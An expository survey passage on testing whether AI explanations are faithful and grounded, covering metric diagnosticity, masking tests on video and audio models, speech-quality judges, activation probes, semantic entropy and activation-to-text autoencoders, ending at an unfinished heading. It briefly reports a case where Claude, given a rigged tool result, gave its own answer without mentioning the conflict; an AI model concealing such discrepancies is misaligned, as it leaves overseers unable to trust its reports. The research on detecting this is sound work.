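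One way to check a faithfulness metric is to give it pairs of explanations for which the more faithful one is known. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, call a metric's success rate on such pairs its diagnosticity:

diagnosticity = *P*(metric prefers explanation *u* to *v*, given that *u* is more faithful)

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations by changing the facts a model relies on, mostly by stating false ones in its prompt. One version of the model treats Rihanna as a researcher, and another treats her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. For the first version, a good metric should score the explanation that calls her a researcher higher than the one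 that calls her a lawyer.

These are the results for tests of chains of thought on three of the four tasks, with two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B:

| Metric | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma | Multi-step, Qwen | Multi-step, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
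| Adding mistakes | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

CC-SHAP compares the input words that contributed most to the answer with those that contributed most to the explanation. Choosing at random would score 0.50, and no metric scored significantly higher on every task with both models. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, scoring significantly above chance in five of eight cases. No metric did so on multi-step questions.

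Replacing the chain of thought with filler was the best test of factual explanations for Qwen, but for Gemma it usually scored the wrong explanation higher. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that truncated chains may differ from a model's training data, so its confidence can drop because the text is unusual. The same objection applies to deleting words from an input. The paraphrasing test may have done better because paraphrased text still reads naturally.

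The fourth task, on analogies, is missing from the table because attempts to give the models false beliefs often seem to have failed. The supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable to the models than the other explanation less than half the time. The researchers also wrote most of the explanations themselves, to make sure the text mentioned the changed facts.

Tests that give only a yes-or-no verdict did far worse. Inserting random words scored 0.00 throughout, and simulatability never exceeded 0.08. These scores are low partly because ties count as failures. If a test rates both explanations as faithful, it scores zero for that pair, whereas random guessing would be right half the time. Measuring how much the model's confidence changed avoids most ties, and it raised the filler test's score on Qwen's factual explanations from 0.01 to 0.82.

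*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) checks its metrics on two models, using an expected faithfulness ranking based on what the models state in their chains of thought. Every metric showed a statistically significant difference between the models, but one ranked them in the opposite order. A significant difference therefore doesn't show that a metric measures faithfulness, and the expected ranking depends on the disputed assumption that a faithful chain of thought states what influenced it.

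Metrics can also disagree about the same explanation. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared two metrics on explanations from four models. The first averages three scores, one of which measures whether the model recognises that it can't answer once the key words are removed. For the second, the model rewrites its explanation to support a different answer, and the original explanation counts as faithful if the model then gives that answer. The two metrics gave conflicting labels to about half the explanations.

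Dhaini and colleagues recommend reporting such disagreement as measurement uncertainty. But the amount of disagreement depends partly on their cutoff, because they labelled only the top quarter of scores on the first metric as faithful. If three quarters of the explanations counted as faithful on the second metric, the labels would differ for at least half of all the explanations, even if both metrics ranked them in the same order.

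## Tests that alter the video or audio

Some video models attach a timestamp and a bounding box to each step of an explanation to mark the evidence for it. A reader can test groundedness by checking whether the box contains what the step describes. To test whether the answer depended on the contents of the box, an experimenter has to hide them and ask the question again.

Removing evidence from a video is harder than deleting a sentence from a text. A kettle that stands on the stove for a whole clip appears in every frame, so hiding it in one or two frames removes very little. A black rectangle may also confuse a model no matter what it covers. Careful researchers therefore compare the effect of each alteration with the effect of an equally large one elsewhere.

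### Blacking out what a model cites

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, trained small models, with 2 to 3 billion parameters, to answer questions about videos in a chain of short steps. Each step asks and answers a sub-question, then cites a span of time and a box. The videos came from CLEVRER, a collection of computer-generated scenes with colliding objects, and NExT-QA, a collection of real videos. Their test has three runs:

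1. Ask the question and record the regions that the model cites.
2. Ask again with those regions blacked out.
3. Ask again with boxes of the same sizes blacked out at random positions on the same frames.

A correct answer flips if it becomes wrong. The researchers call the difference between the second and third runs the cite gap:

cite gap = share of correct answers that flip when the cited boxes are masked − share that flip when equal boxes elsewhere are masked

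These are the pooled results for five models on each collection:

| | CLEVRER (synthetic) | NExT-QA (real) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips, cited boxes masked | 9.7% | 2.3% |
| Flips, equal boxes elsewhere | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| Cite gap | 5.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Ratio | 2.2 | 1.1 |

Out of 1,000 correct answers about synthetic videos, 97 flip when the cited boxes disappear. But 45 flip when the same area disappears elsewhere, which leaves 52 that depend on what was in the boxes. For real videos, only two out of 1,000 are left. (The paper gives gaps of 5.3 and 0.3 points, calculated before rounding.)

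The two columns combine results from different sets of five models, but the contrast also appears in one model trained on both datasets, which had a gap of 8.9 points on CLEVRER and 0.3 on NExT-QA.

Answers about the real videos in NExT-QA depended less on the video. Blacking out every frame flipped 29% of correct answers, compared with 48% on CLEVRER. This doesn't explain the small gap between masking the cited boxes and masking other boxes, because the gap was still small among the NExT-QA answers that did need the video (4.5% flipped compared with 3.9%).

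The small gap could also be due to overlap between the random boxes and the cited area. NExT-QA boxes are large, so a random box covers 38% to 40% of the cited area on average and removes some of the same evidence. But the gap was still only 0 to 0.6 points when the random boxes missed the cited area completely.

### Boxes in the right place

Checking the boxes' locations would not have revealed the difference between the two collections. For the four models trained on CLEVRER chains, 76% to 78% of the boxes on CLEVRER matched the object they named. Two boxes match if their overlap is at least half the area they cover together. NExT-QA has no object annotations, so the researchers used an object detector. About 60% of the cited boxes matched the detector's box for the named person or thing, compared with 17% to 19% of random boxes.

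Both sets of boxes pass because the check only tests whether a box is on the thing that the step names. If a model writes "Where is the white dog?" and draws a box around the white dog, the box passes even if the dog is irrelevant to the answer.

The detector check on the NExT-QA boxes is fairly lenient. The detector belongs to the same family as the one that drew the boxes in the training data, so a match partly shows that the model learned to imitate that kind of detector. One of the researchers inspected 301 steps by hand and found the box on the named thing in only 52% of them. But bad boxes don't explain the result, because the cite gap stayed between −0.1 and 1.1 points in the cases where every box matched the detector.

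### Masking the named object on every frame

The models saw 16 frames of each video. On NExT-QA, a citation covered about two of those frames, but the person or thing it named was visible in 14 on average, so a model could usually still find it in a later frame after the cited part was masked.

To rule this out, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy devised the entity-track test. The detector looks for everything the chain names in all 16 frames, and the experimenter blacks out whatever it finds, along with the cited boxes. The control blacks out boxes of the same sizes elsewhere in the same frames. In the two models they tested, the entity-track test flipped 10.2% of correct answers, and the control flipped 5.5%. The models judged each answer option separately with a yes or a no. Among correct yes answers, the test flipped 18.0% and the control 7.6%.

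So the answers depended on the things the chains named, but hardly at all on the boxes the chains cited. The result also held when the control boxes mostly covered other people and objects in the video, which rules out that hiding just any object would have had the same effect.

Repetition across frames is only part of the explanation. CLEVRER's objects also stay in view, yet masking a box on one or two frames had a clear effect. Blacking out the decisive objects for a whole video flipped 56.3% of correct answers, compared with 9.7% for the cited boxes.

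The training data probably explain the rest. For CLEVRER, a program worked out each answer from a full record of the scene, and the researchers turned its steps into the chain, so the chain cites the objects and events that the answer follows from. For NExT-QA, a larger model that had been told the correct option wrote two to four observations, and a detector supplied the boxes. The researchers then paired the same observations with the correct option, labelled "yes", and with a wrong option, labelled "no". In a sample of 100 of these chains, 92 only located and described things.

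The models learned to write the same sort of chain. One of the researchers read 100 of them and judged that the steps supported the model's verdict in 63. The share was about the same for correct verdicts (50 of 79) and wrong ones (13 of 21), so whether a chain supported its verdict did not indicate whether the verdict was correct.

This account fits the results but has not been tested. The two collections differ in how long the evidence stays visible, how the chains cite it and what the chains contain. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy suggest training on CLEVRER with NExT-QA-style chains, which would help separate the effects of these differences.

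### Limits of the cite gap

The cite gap tests whether the cited pixels were necessary. It resembles the comprehensiveness measure for text and uses a random mask as its baseline. The researchers never showed a model only the cited regions, so they can't say whether those regions were sufficient.

A positive gap shows that a chain points to pixels the answer depends on, but not that the model reached its answer through the chain. The answer might have depended on those pixels without the chain. On CLEVRER, models that write no chain also lost more correct answers when the annotated evidence was masked than when other regions were.

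A small gap is as ambiguous as low comprehensiveness, because the model may have found a substitute for the cited box once it was masked. When the NExT-QA boxes were masked, the models cited the blacked-out region again in only 14% to 17% of steps and usually cited another part of the same frame instead, which fits this explanation. But the citations were unstable even when the mask was somewhere else. The models then repeated their original box in only about half the steps, although nearly all the answers stayed the same.

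A smaller gap does not necessarily mean less faithful explanations if the control's flip rate has also fallen. Further training with reinforcement learning cut one model's gap on CLEVRER from 8.9 to 4.2 points, but the control's flip rate also halved, so the ratio of the two hardly changed and the model had become less sensitive to black boxes in general.

All of this comes from small models that the researchers trained themselves. They did not test any released model that cites regions of a video.

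### Hiding the moment of the event

A similar control works for time. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Evidence*, studied models that state when an event happens, such as "another person is fixing a doorknob". They measured how much the log-probability of the correct interval dropped when they blacked out the frames that show the event, and subtracted the drop from blacking out equally many other frames:

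evidence dependence = drop with the event masked − drop with other frames masked

Keeping the answer fixed avoids a weakness of flip rates. If a model gives a new interval after masking, it may have lost its evidence or just made a different guess.

Six versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained for accuracy were 9 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the original, but none depended measurably more on the event. The original already depended on it, losing 69% of its correct answers when the event was masked, relative to the control mask.

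Jin and colleagues also tested whether the frames showing an event are enough to guide a model's answer and whether the model needs them. When they moved the event to another part of the video, three publicly released models followed it there 15 to 21 points more often than the original model did. The event's frames were enough to guide these models more often, but the models didn't depend on those frames any more than the original did. Some models also answered when there was nothing to see. One version, trained on 2,400 examples, gave a time interval for 78% of all-black videos, compared with 12% for the original.

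The same measurement can serve as a training target. Rewarding a model for losing confidence when the event disappears taught it to react to any edit. When the reward included the control, dependence rose by 1.63, compared with chance differences of at most 0.23 between training runs, and accuracy rose by 4.4 points. These results concern answers, as the researchers scored each interval without the reasoning that two of the models normally write first.

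Another option is to keep all the frames but change their order. *INFACT* (2026) shuffles or reverses them for questions that depend on sequence. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.719 for sensitivity to this change and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.337, so explanations from Qwen3-VL-8B that cite the order of events deserve more suspicion.

### Noise, silence and a misleading voice

Mousavi and colleagues altered both the recording and the written reasoning for two audio models, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni. They took questions from MMAR, MMAU (which tests expert-level audio understanding) and SAKURA (which covers animals, languages, emotions and speakers' gender).

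After each change to the recording, they checked whether the answer was still correct. A judge model also compared the new chain of thought with the one for the original recording and rated their similarity from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (identical in meaning). These are some of the average ratings:

| Recording | Audio Flamingo 3, animals | Audio Flamingo 3, MMAU | Qwen2.5-Omni, animals | Qwen2.5-Omni, MMAU |
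|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth silenced | 4.60 | 4.41 | 4.68 | 4.45 |
| Noise 100 times as powerful as the sound | 2.89 | 3.57 | 2.45 | 3.22 |
| Complete silence | 3.01 | 3.65 | 2.35 | 3.39 |

If a model describes barking in a recording of a dog and writes much the same about a silent recording, it has invented the bark in the silent one. Mousavi and colleagues therefore take Audio Flamingo 3's rating of 3.65 for silent MMAU recordings as a sign of hallucination. Qwen2.5-Omni often wrote that it could hear nothing, which lowered its ratings.

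The evidence is indirect, because the judge model compared two texts and never checked either against the audio. Both chains answer the same question and discuss the same options, so they will share some content even if neither describes a sound. The researchers report no baseline for this overlap, such as a comparison of chains for two unrelated recordings with the same question. A low rating doesn't prove honesty either, since a model could invent a different sound the second time. The contrast between the models is also weaker than it seems, because Qwen2.5-Omni's 3.39 on silent MMAU recordings is close to Audio Flamingo 3's 3.65, and its rating on questions about gender was slightly higher (2.95 against 2.87).

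Zhao and colleagues played models a recording with no intelligible speech, and many of the models wrote fluent transcriptions, from everyday remarks to long statements about unrelated subjects. These examples are more direct because, as with descriptions of missing images, readers can see that the words are fabricated without comparing two explanations.

Both of Mousavi and colleagues' models maintained their performance until the noise was as strong as the recording or random silences covered more than 60% of it. If the question is which animal is calling, this may only mean that the animal calls more than once, just as the dog in a video stays visible in other frames.

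In a harder test, Mousavi and colleagues used questions that need both speech and background sounds, then silenced one or the other. The models relied mainly on the speech, yet their answers were further from the reference with only speech than with only background sounds. The researchers suggest that models can invent details more easily from spoken words than from background sounds.

Another test added a synthetic voice that repeated a wrong answer, no louder than the original sound. Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy at identifying animals fell from about 75% to about 25%. The model used the audio in this case, but relied on the wrong part of it. An explanation that cites the voice would be grounded in the recording, although the voice is poor evidence of which animal is present.

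### Answers that follow the reasoning

Mousavi and colleagues then left the recording unchanged and applied the four standard edits to the chain of thought. Paraphrasing it rarely changed the answer. Cutting it short, adding mistakes or replacing it with dummy text changed the answer more often as the damage increased.

They conclude that the answers follow the reasoning but the reasoning is only weakly tied to the sound, which they call a "multimodal disconnect". The imaginary explanation that cites a ringing telephone in the kettle clip has the same fault, since it is faithful but ungrounded.

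The first half of that conclusion needs some caution because the researchers prompted the models to answer based on the edited chain, which may have encouraged them to follow it. The two models are also old.

*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* reports a similar pattern for images. Some models include visual material in their chains of thought. Corrupting that material barely affected the models' answers, while corrupting the text changed the answers a good deal.

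Li and colleagues describe the opposite failure, calling a chain "decoration" if it has no causal effect on the answer. But they apply the label to models with high accuracy and low scores for their explanations, and neither figure measures whether changing the chain would change the answer.

Training can make a model's answer depend more on its explanation. *VeriSpoof* (2026) trains an audio model to detect synthetic speech and state which part of a recording is fake. In a fifth of the training examples with explanations, the researchers reverse that statement, for instance by replacing a time span with "none", and train the model to give the verdict that matches the reversed statement. They never train it to write the reversed statement. A model that learns this will follow a wrong statement as readily as a right one, so the method is only useful if the statements are also grounded.

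### Whether models use the right sound

In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured which parts of a recording influenced five audio models' answers. They built ten-second scenes from separate sounds, so they knew when each sound occurred, and asked the models yes-or-no questions about the presence, order and number of sounds.

They divided each recording into 20 windows of half a second, then silenced and restored windows in different orders. The average change in the model's preference for its answer gives each window's attribution, known as a Shapley value. Two formulas summarise the result:

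attribution mass = attribution within the target sound / attribution in the whole recording

density ratio = attribution mass / share of the recording that the target sound occupies

For example, a one-second bark takes up 10% of a ten-second scene. If it receives 25% of the attribution (an invented figure), the density ratio is 2.5. Morais and colleagues call an answer grounded if the ratio is above 1. They use "grounded" to describe the answer's dependence on the sound, not claims in a written explanation.

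By this measure, 66.6% to 72.5% of the wrong answers were grounded. Morais and colleagues conclude that models usually find the right sound and then misinterpret it. But their figures imply that about 69% to 73% of all answers were grounded, so the measure barely distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. The models attend to the target sound more than chance would predict, but a ratio just above 1 is a low threshold and doesn't establish that a model identified the sound. The attributions are also rough estimates, based on about five orders of masking per question.

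Changing the scene gives clearer evidence because it doesn't depend on attributions. The researchers removed sounds, repeated them or reversed their order. When the correct answer changed, Qwen3-Omni changed its answer 45.9% of the time and Audio Flamingo Next only 22.8%. When the researchers changed something irrelevant, such as the background, the five models still changed 9.3% to 20.1% of their answers.

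In *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence*, Zhang, Li and Du (2026) use the name TRACE for a different test. They ask a model whether a sound is present in a mixture, then delete either that sound or one of the others. The model should be less confident that the sound is present when that sound has been deleted than when it hasn't.

In one mixture of a creaking door and footsteps, Qwen3-Omni correctly reported the creak, with a score of 3.63 for "present" over "absent". Removing only the creak lowered the score to 2.87, but removing only the footsteps lowered it more, to 0.88. An experimenter who tested only the first change would have seen the score drop and might have concluded that the model was relying on the creak.

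Across eight models, 6.3% of 18,911 correct answers failed the test, and checking only for a drop after deleting the target would have missed 42.5% of these failures. More worryingly, for 27.3% of the correct answers, the model still reported the sound after it was removed.

### Whether explanations name the cue

The audio tests so far show what affects an answer, but they don't check whether the explanation mentions it. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for six models that judge speech quality. Developers use such models to evaluate and train speech systems. Five of the six can compare two clips and explain their choice.

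The researchers changed one property of a clip at a time and presented each pair in both orders. A win for the changed clip counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so an average of 0.5 means no preference. Fifteen people judged a smaller sample of the pairs.

| Changed clip | Compared with | Judges' mean preference | Listeners' mean preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 dB louder | The same clip, unchanged | 0.578 | 0.612 |
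| Richer wording | A concise sentence with the same meaning | 0.707 | 0.547 |
| Sad delivery | Neutral delivery | 0.403 | 0.217 |
| Happy delivery | Neutral delivery | 0.531 | 0.407 |

Raising the volume by 6 dB doubles the signal's amplitude without changing the speech. All five judges preferred the louder clip, as did the listeners, by a slightly larger margin. Huo and colleagues still treat the judges' preference as a flaw, because a speech system could earn a better score just by raising the volume.

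The judges and the listeners differed more clearly over richer wording. The judges chose the longer sentence much more often, while the listeners had no significant preference. Length alone didn't cause the judges' preference, because padding the concise clip with silence or repeating it did not make them choose it. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to ignore length made almost no difference.

Both the judges and the listeners marked down sad speech, the listeners more severely. Three of the five judges significantly preferred happy speech to neutral speech, while the listeners leaned toward neutral. The listeners heard only 12 to 18 pairs for each change, so small differences between their preferences and the judges' mean little.

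The explanations rarely mentioned the property that had changed, and instead used words such as "naturalness" and "prosody" for almost everything. For the loudness test, Huo and colleagues searched the explanations given by one judge, UniSRM. None contained "loud" or "volume", and fewer than 1% referred to level, amplitude or decibels.

Even faithful explanations from a judge would not mention loudness every time, because loudness didn't decide every comparison. UniSRM's preference for the louder clip was 0.575, which is 0.075 above neutral. Each verdict that switched from the quieter clip to the louder one adds a full point, and each tie that became a win for the louder clip adds half a point. Loudness may therefore have decided only 7.5% to 15% of those comparisons, so the low rate of mentions is weaker evidence than it first seems.

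When the researchers added a second of silence to each end of a clip, UniSRM's preference for that clip fell to 0.069, so the padded clip almost always lost. The model's explanations never used the word "silence", and only 1.25% mentioned padding or the beginning or end of the clip. Explanations mentioned repetition more often. When a clip repeated its sentence, four judges mentioned the repetition in 5.7% to 27.9% of their explanations.

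Searching explanations for specific words can miss descriptions that use other words. One judge gave a neutral recording 9 out of 10 and a sad one 2, and described the sad one as flat and slow with long pauses. Those differences were audible, but the judge called them robotic and did not mention that the speaker might sound sad. Huo and colleagues draw conclusions only about the content of the explanations, since a judge may register a cue internally without naming it.

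Counting mentions works better if the experimenter also measures how much each change affected the model's answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) does this for images. An editing program removes one object, such as a backpack, and the researchers correlate the size of the shift in the model's answer probabilities with whether its explanations mention the object. If explanations reflect what affected the answer, they should mention the objects whose removal has large effects.

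In eight openly available models, chains of thought sometimes left out an object whose removal had a large effect on the answer and mentioned one whose removal hardly mattered. The researchers also had the editing program redraw images without removing anything. This shifted the answers less than removing an object did, so editing flaws alone don't explain the results.

Explanations written after the answer, which can't have produced it, still followed the effects more closely than chains of thought written before it.

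## Evidence from a model's internal activity

Most of the tests so far use only the model's inputs and outputs, but anyone with the model's weights can also record its activations, the lists of numbers that represent its internal state at each layer and position. Some researchers train small classifiers that use these numbers to predict whether a model is making something up. Others train a second model to describe the numbers in words, and those descriptions need checking like any other explanation.

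### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation and predicts a label. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

*P*(fabricated) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the activation, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*). A real activation contains thousands of numbers, but suppose *h* has only two, 2 and −1, the weights are 1 and 0.5, and the constant is −0.5. The sum is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the probability is σ(1) ≈ 0.73. To train the probe, researchers collect activations with known labels and adjust the weights until the predictions fit the labels.

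A probe adds almost no computation, because the model produces its activations anyway. But its reliability is limited by the quality of its training labels, and it can succeed for the wrong reason. If invented explanations tend to be longer, for example, the probe may learn to recognise length. Even a perfect probe shows only that the activations contain some information, not that the model used it. Ananthula and Kumarappan's classifiers could predict the correct verdict on a proof from the model's activations even when the model wrote the wrong one.

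### Probing for mirages

*Mirage Probes* looks for the mirage effect, in which a model describes an image it doesn't have, in cases where the model does have one. The researchers ask each question with and without the image and infer a label from the two responses:

| Label | What the model does without the image |
|---|---|
| Mirage-like | Gives the same answer in similar words |
| Non-mirage-like | Expresses uncertainty because the image is missing, or says it can't answer |
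| Ambiguous (left out) | Answers as if it had the image, but with a different answer or different wording |

GPT-4o-mini also rewords each question four times. If the responses to some versions get the first label and others get the second, the researchers keep one response with each label. The two responses concern the same image and nearly the same question, so a probe trained on such pairs can't rely on the topic to tell the labels apart.

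The labels can be wrong in both directions. A model may use an X-ray to diagnose pneumonia when it would have given the same diagnosis without the image, and its answer is then labelled mirage-like even though it used the image. A model that detects when an image is missing may still fail to use one that is present. The researchers tried two other labelling rules but dropped them because the probes became much less accurate. Since probe accuracy helped decide which labels were kept, it is not evidence that the labels are right.

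The table shows results for two openly available models, with probes trained on the paired responses. The baseline is a classifier given only the words of the response. Guessing would score 50%.

| | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, probe | 75.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, words only | 61.9% | 57.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-32B-VL, probe | 72.0% | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-32B-VL, words only | 59.1% | 54.8% | 45.5% |

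The probe beats the baseline by about 13 points for both models on the radiology questions of VQA-RAD, and by 1 to 12 points elsewhere. One result in the appendix contradicts the paper's claim that its probes always beat the baseline. For another type of activation, the Ovis probe scored 63.3% on MedXpertQA, below the baseline's 66.7%. There were only 18 paired responses for that model and benchmark, so neither figure is very reliable.

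A second kind of probe uses the difference between the activations recorded with and without the image. It reaches 97.4% and 96.0% on VQA-RAD, and the paper recommends it as a detector. These figures are close to circular, because the label comes from comparing the two responses and the probe also needs both runs. Anyone who has done the second run can apply the labelling rule to the text without a probe. The real test is the probe that uses a single activation, which is right 57% to 72% of the time for the larger model.

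A practical detector would also have to work on unfamiliar questions. *Mirage Probes* doesn't report how a probe trained on one benchmark does on another. The nearest test uses GPT-5-mini's labels to divide the MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA questions by whether a person would need the image to answer them. Probes trained on questions that don't need the image scored 60.0% on questions of that kind and 61.4% on questions that do. Probes trained on questions that need the image scored 58.0% on questions of that kind and 58.2% on questions that don't. Accuracy didn't drop when the probes were tested on the other kind of question, but it was low to begin with.

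The paper suggests that mirages have two different causes. A model may answer from clues in the text and ignore the image, or it may build up a false image internally and answer from that. To measure how much the text helps, the researchers compare the probability of the right answer given the question with its probability given only "What is the answer?":

Prior Harnessing Index = log *P*(right answer | question) − log *P*(right answer | empty question)

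For Ovis, the average is 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where the question makes the right answer less likely. GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the mirage-like VQA-RAD examples as needing the image, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. The researchers infer that mirages on VQA-RAD mostly come from false internal images.

If the researchers are right, the two kinds of mirage differ in faithfulness. An explanation that describes a nonexistent image is ungrounded in both cases. It may still be faithful if the model formed a false internal image and based its answer on that, but it is unfaithful if the answer came from the wording of the question. The evidence is indirect, because a question whose text doesn't help could also lead to an ordinary wrong guess with no internal image. The researchers call their account a hypothesis and say that testing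 it would require intervening on the activations.

### Disagreement between samples

An older method needs neither labels nor access to activations. Farquhar and colleagues introduced semantic entropy for this purpose in 2024. The experimenter asks a model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and measures how widely they are spread:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p*(group) × log₂ *p*(group)

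Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other, so "the kettle whistled" and "a whistle came from the kettle" go in one group. Suppose a model is asked ten times what can be heard in the kettle clip. If nine answers mention the whistle and one mentions a dog, the entropy across the groups is 0.47 bits. If the answers fall into groups of four, three, two and one, the entropy is 1.85 bits, which suggests that the model is guessing.

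The method detects fabrications that vary from one attempt to the next. It would probably have flagged Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses of nonexistent scans, because they ranged from "normal" to melanoma. But it misses fabrications that the model repeats. A model that reports a thud in every muted video of a falling skateboarder has an entropy of zero, even though every report is false.

Long explanations are harder to check by comparing samples, because two of them rarely agree on everything. The checker has to separate the claims and test each one, which takes many extra samples. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) instead trained probes to score each token as the model writes it. To label the training data, they had a language model search the web for the names, dates and citations in long answers and mark the fabricated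 ones.

On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the probes reached an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which also takes more compute. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fabricated item a higher score than a genuine one, so guessing would give 0.5. But the probes' labels come from the web, so they measure truth about the world rather than groundedness. A web search can't show whether a dog barks in the kettle clip, so a probe for explanations of videos would need labels from people or models that had watched them.

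### Turning activations into text

A probe can answer only the question it was trained on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that has no fixed question. One model, the activation verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text. A second model, the activation reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Both start as copies of the target model, the one under study. Each round of training has four steps:

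1. Run the target model on a piece of text and save its activation *h* at one layer and one position.
2. Have the verbalizer write an explanation of *h*.
3. Have the reconstructor turn the explanation into a new activation *ĥ*.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to bring *ĥ* closer to *h*, and reward the verbalizer for explanations that lead to accurate reconstructions.

The quantity that training reduces is the reconstruction loss, the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

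*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

To make the loss easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the mean activation *h̄*:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for guessing the mean. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, 0.6 and 0.8, and the reconstructor returns 0.8 and 0.6. The squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the average squared distance is also 0.08, and guessing the mean would give an average of 0.40, the fraction of variance explained is 1 − 0.08/0.40 = 0.80.

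Training from scratch fails because the verbalizer has never received an activation as input and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore first train the verbalizer and the reconstructor on guesses written by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would probably be processing at the end of each one. This warm start brings the fraction of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. After that training, the verbalizer's explanations still have the style of the guesses and may keep some of their content.

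In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, Claude has not yet written the next one, but the explanation already mentions a rabbit several times. Claude then ends the couplet with "rabbit". The same explanation quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

The explanations could be a private code that only the reconstructor can decode. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. Reconstruction quality fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information.

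### Which claims turn out to be false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the invented claims confabulations. They studied them by running the Opus 4.6 version on ordinary documents. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the claims about each document and judged whether the document supported them, though it occasionally made mistakes.

False claims about the document were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the verbalizer's text allowed the activation to be rebuilt more accurately. Results improved with training, though sometimes only a little, on five other tests, which measured whether the explanations contained information that the activation was expected to hold. On a classification test, the Opus 4.6 version's score rose from 83% to 86%.

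More specific claims were less reliable. The documents supported about 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims that named a person or thing, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most false claims were at least related to the subject. For example, one explanation of a text about Korean historical records wrongly stated that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. A strict judge might reject such a claim even when a document mentions the work by its English title, the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty, so some of the recorded errors may only be differences in naming.

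Claims that recurred were also more likely to be true. The researchers ran the verbalizer on the last ten positions of each document and counted how often a claim made at the final position had appeared at the earlier ones. Like semantic entropy, this check helps only against errors that vary. Neighbouring activations have much in common, so the verbalizer could misread all of them in the same way.

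Finally, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from the explanations one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the document worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. We would expect this if true claims carry more information about the activation. But the differences appear only in averages, and the researchers consider the reconstructor a weak check on any single claim.

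### Claims about the text and claims about the model

All of these results concern claims about the document. If an explanation mentions a white jacket, a reader can check the prompt and see that there is no jacket. A claim that the model plans to rhyme with "rabbit" describes something inside the model, so it can't be checked against the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, warns that the errors found in claims about the text could extend to claims about the model's reasoning, which are harder to verify.

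A verbalizer that is right about 64% of themes could be more or less accurate when it describes a model's plans and suspicions. Nobody can calculate its accuracy on those, because nobody has a list of the model's actual plans and suspicions to compare with.

The verbalizer receives only the activation, so its explanation should describe what the activation contains. Comparing the explanation with the document is an imperfect test of this, even for claims about the document. The verbalizer may guess a likely detail from the theme, and the detail may be true of the document even though the activation doesn't encode it. If the model has misread the document, a claim can be right about the model but false of the document.

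An example of the second case comes from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the explanations described the user as a native Russian speaker well before the reply began. Nothing in the prompt established this, so the claim would have failed a groundedness check. The most suggestive cue was the word "vodka", but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". The claim was still useful evidence about the model. The explanations led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and the researchers later found examples that paired an English translation of a prompt with a reply left in the original language.

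This discovery is some of the best support for the method, because the explanations led to a prediction that the researchers could check elsewhere. In another case, a code tool was rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool. Using a separate technique, which traces how internal features influence an output, the researchers also found that the precomputed answer outweighed the tool's result.

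### Editing an explanation to change the model

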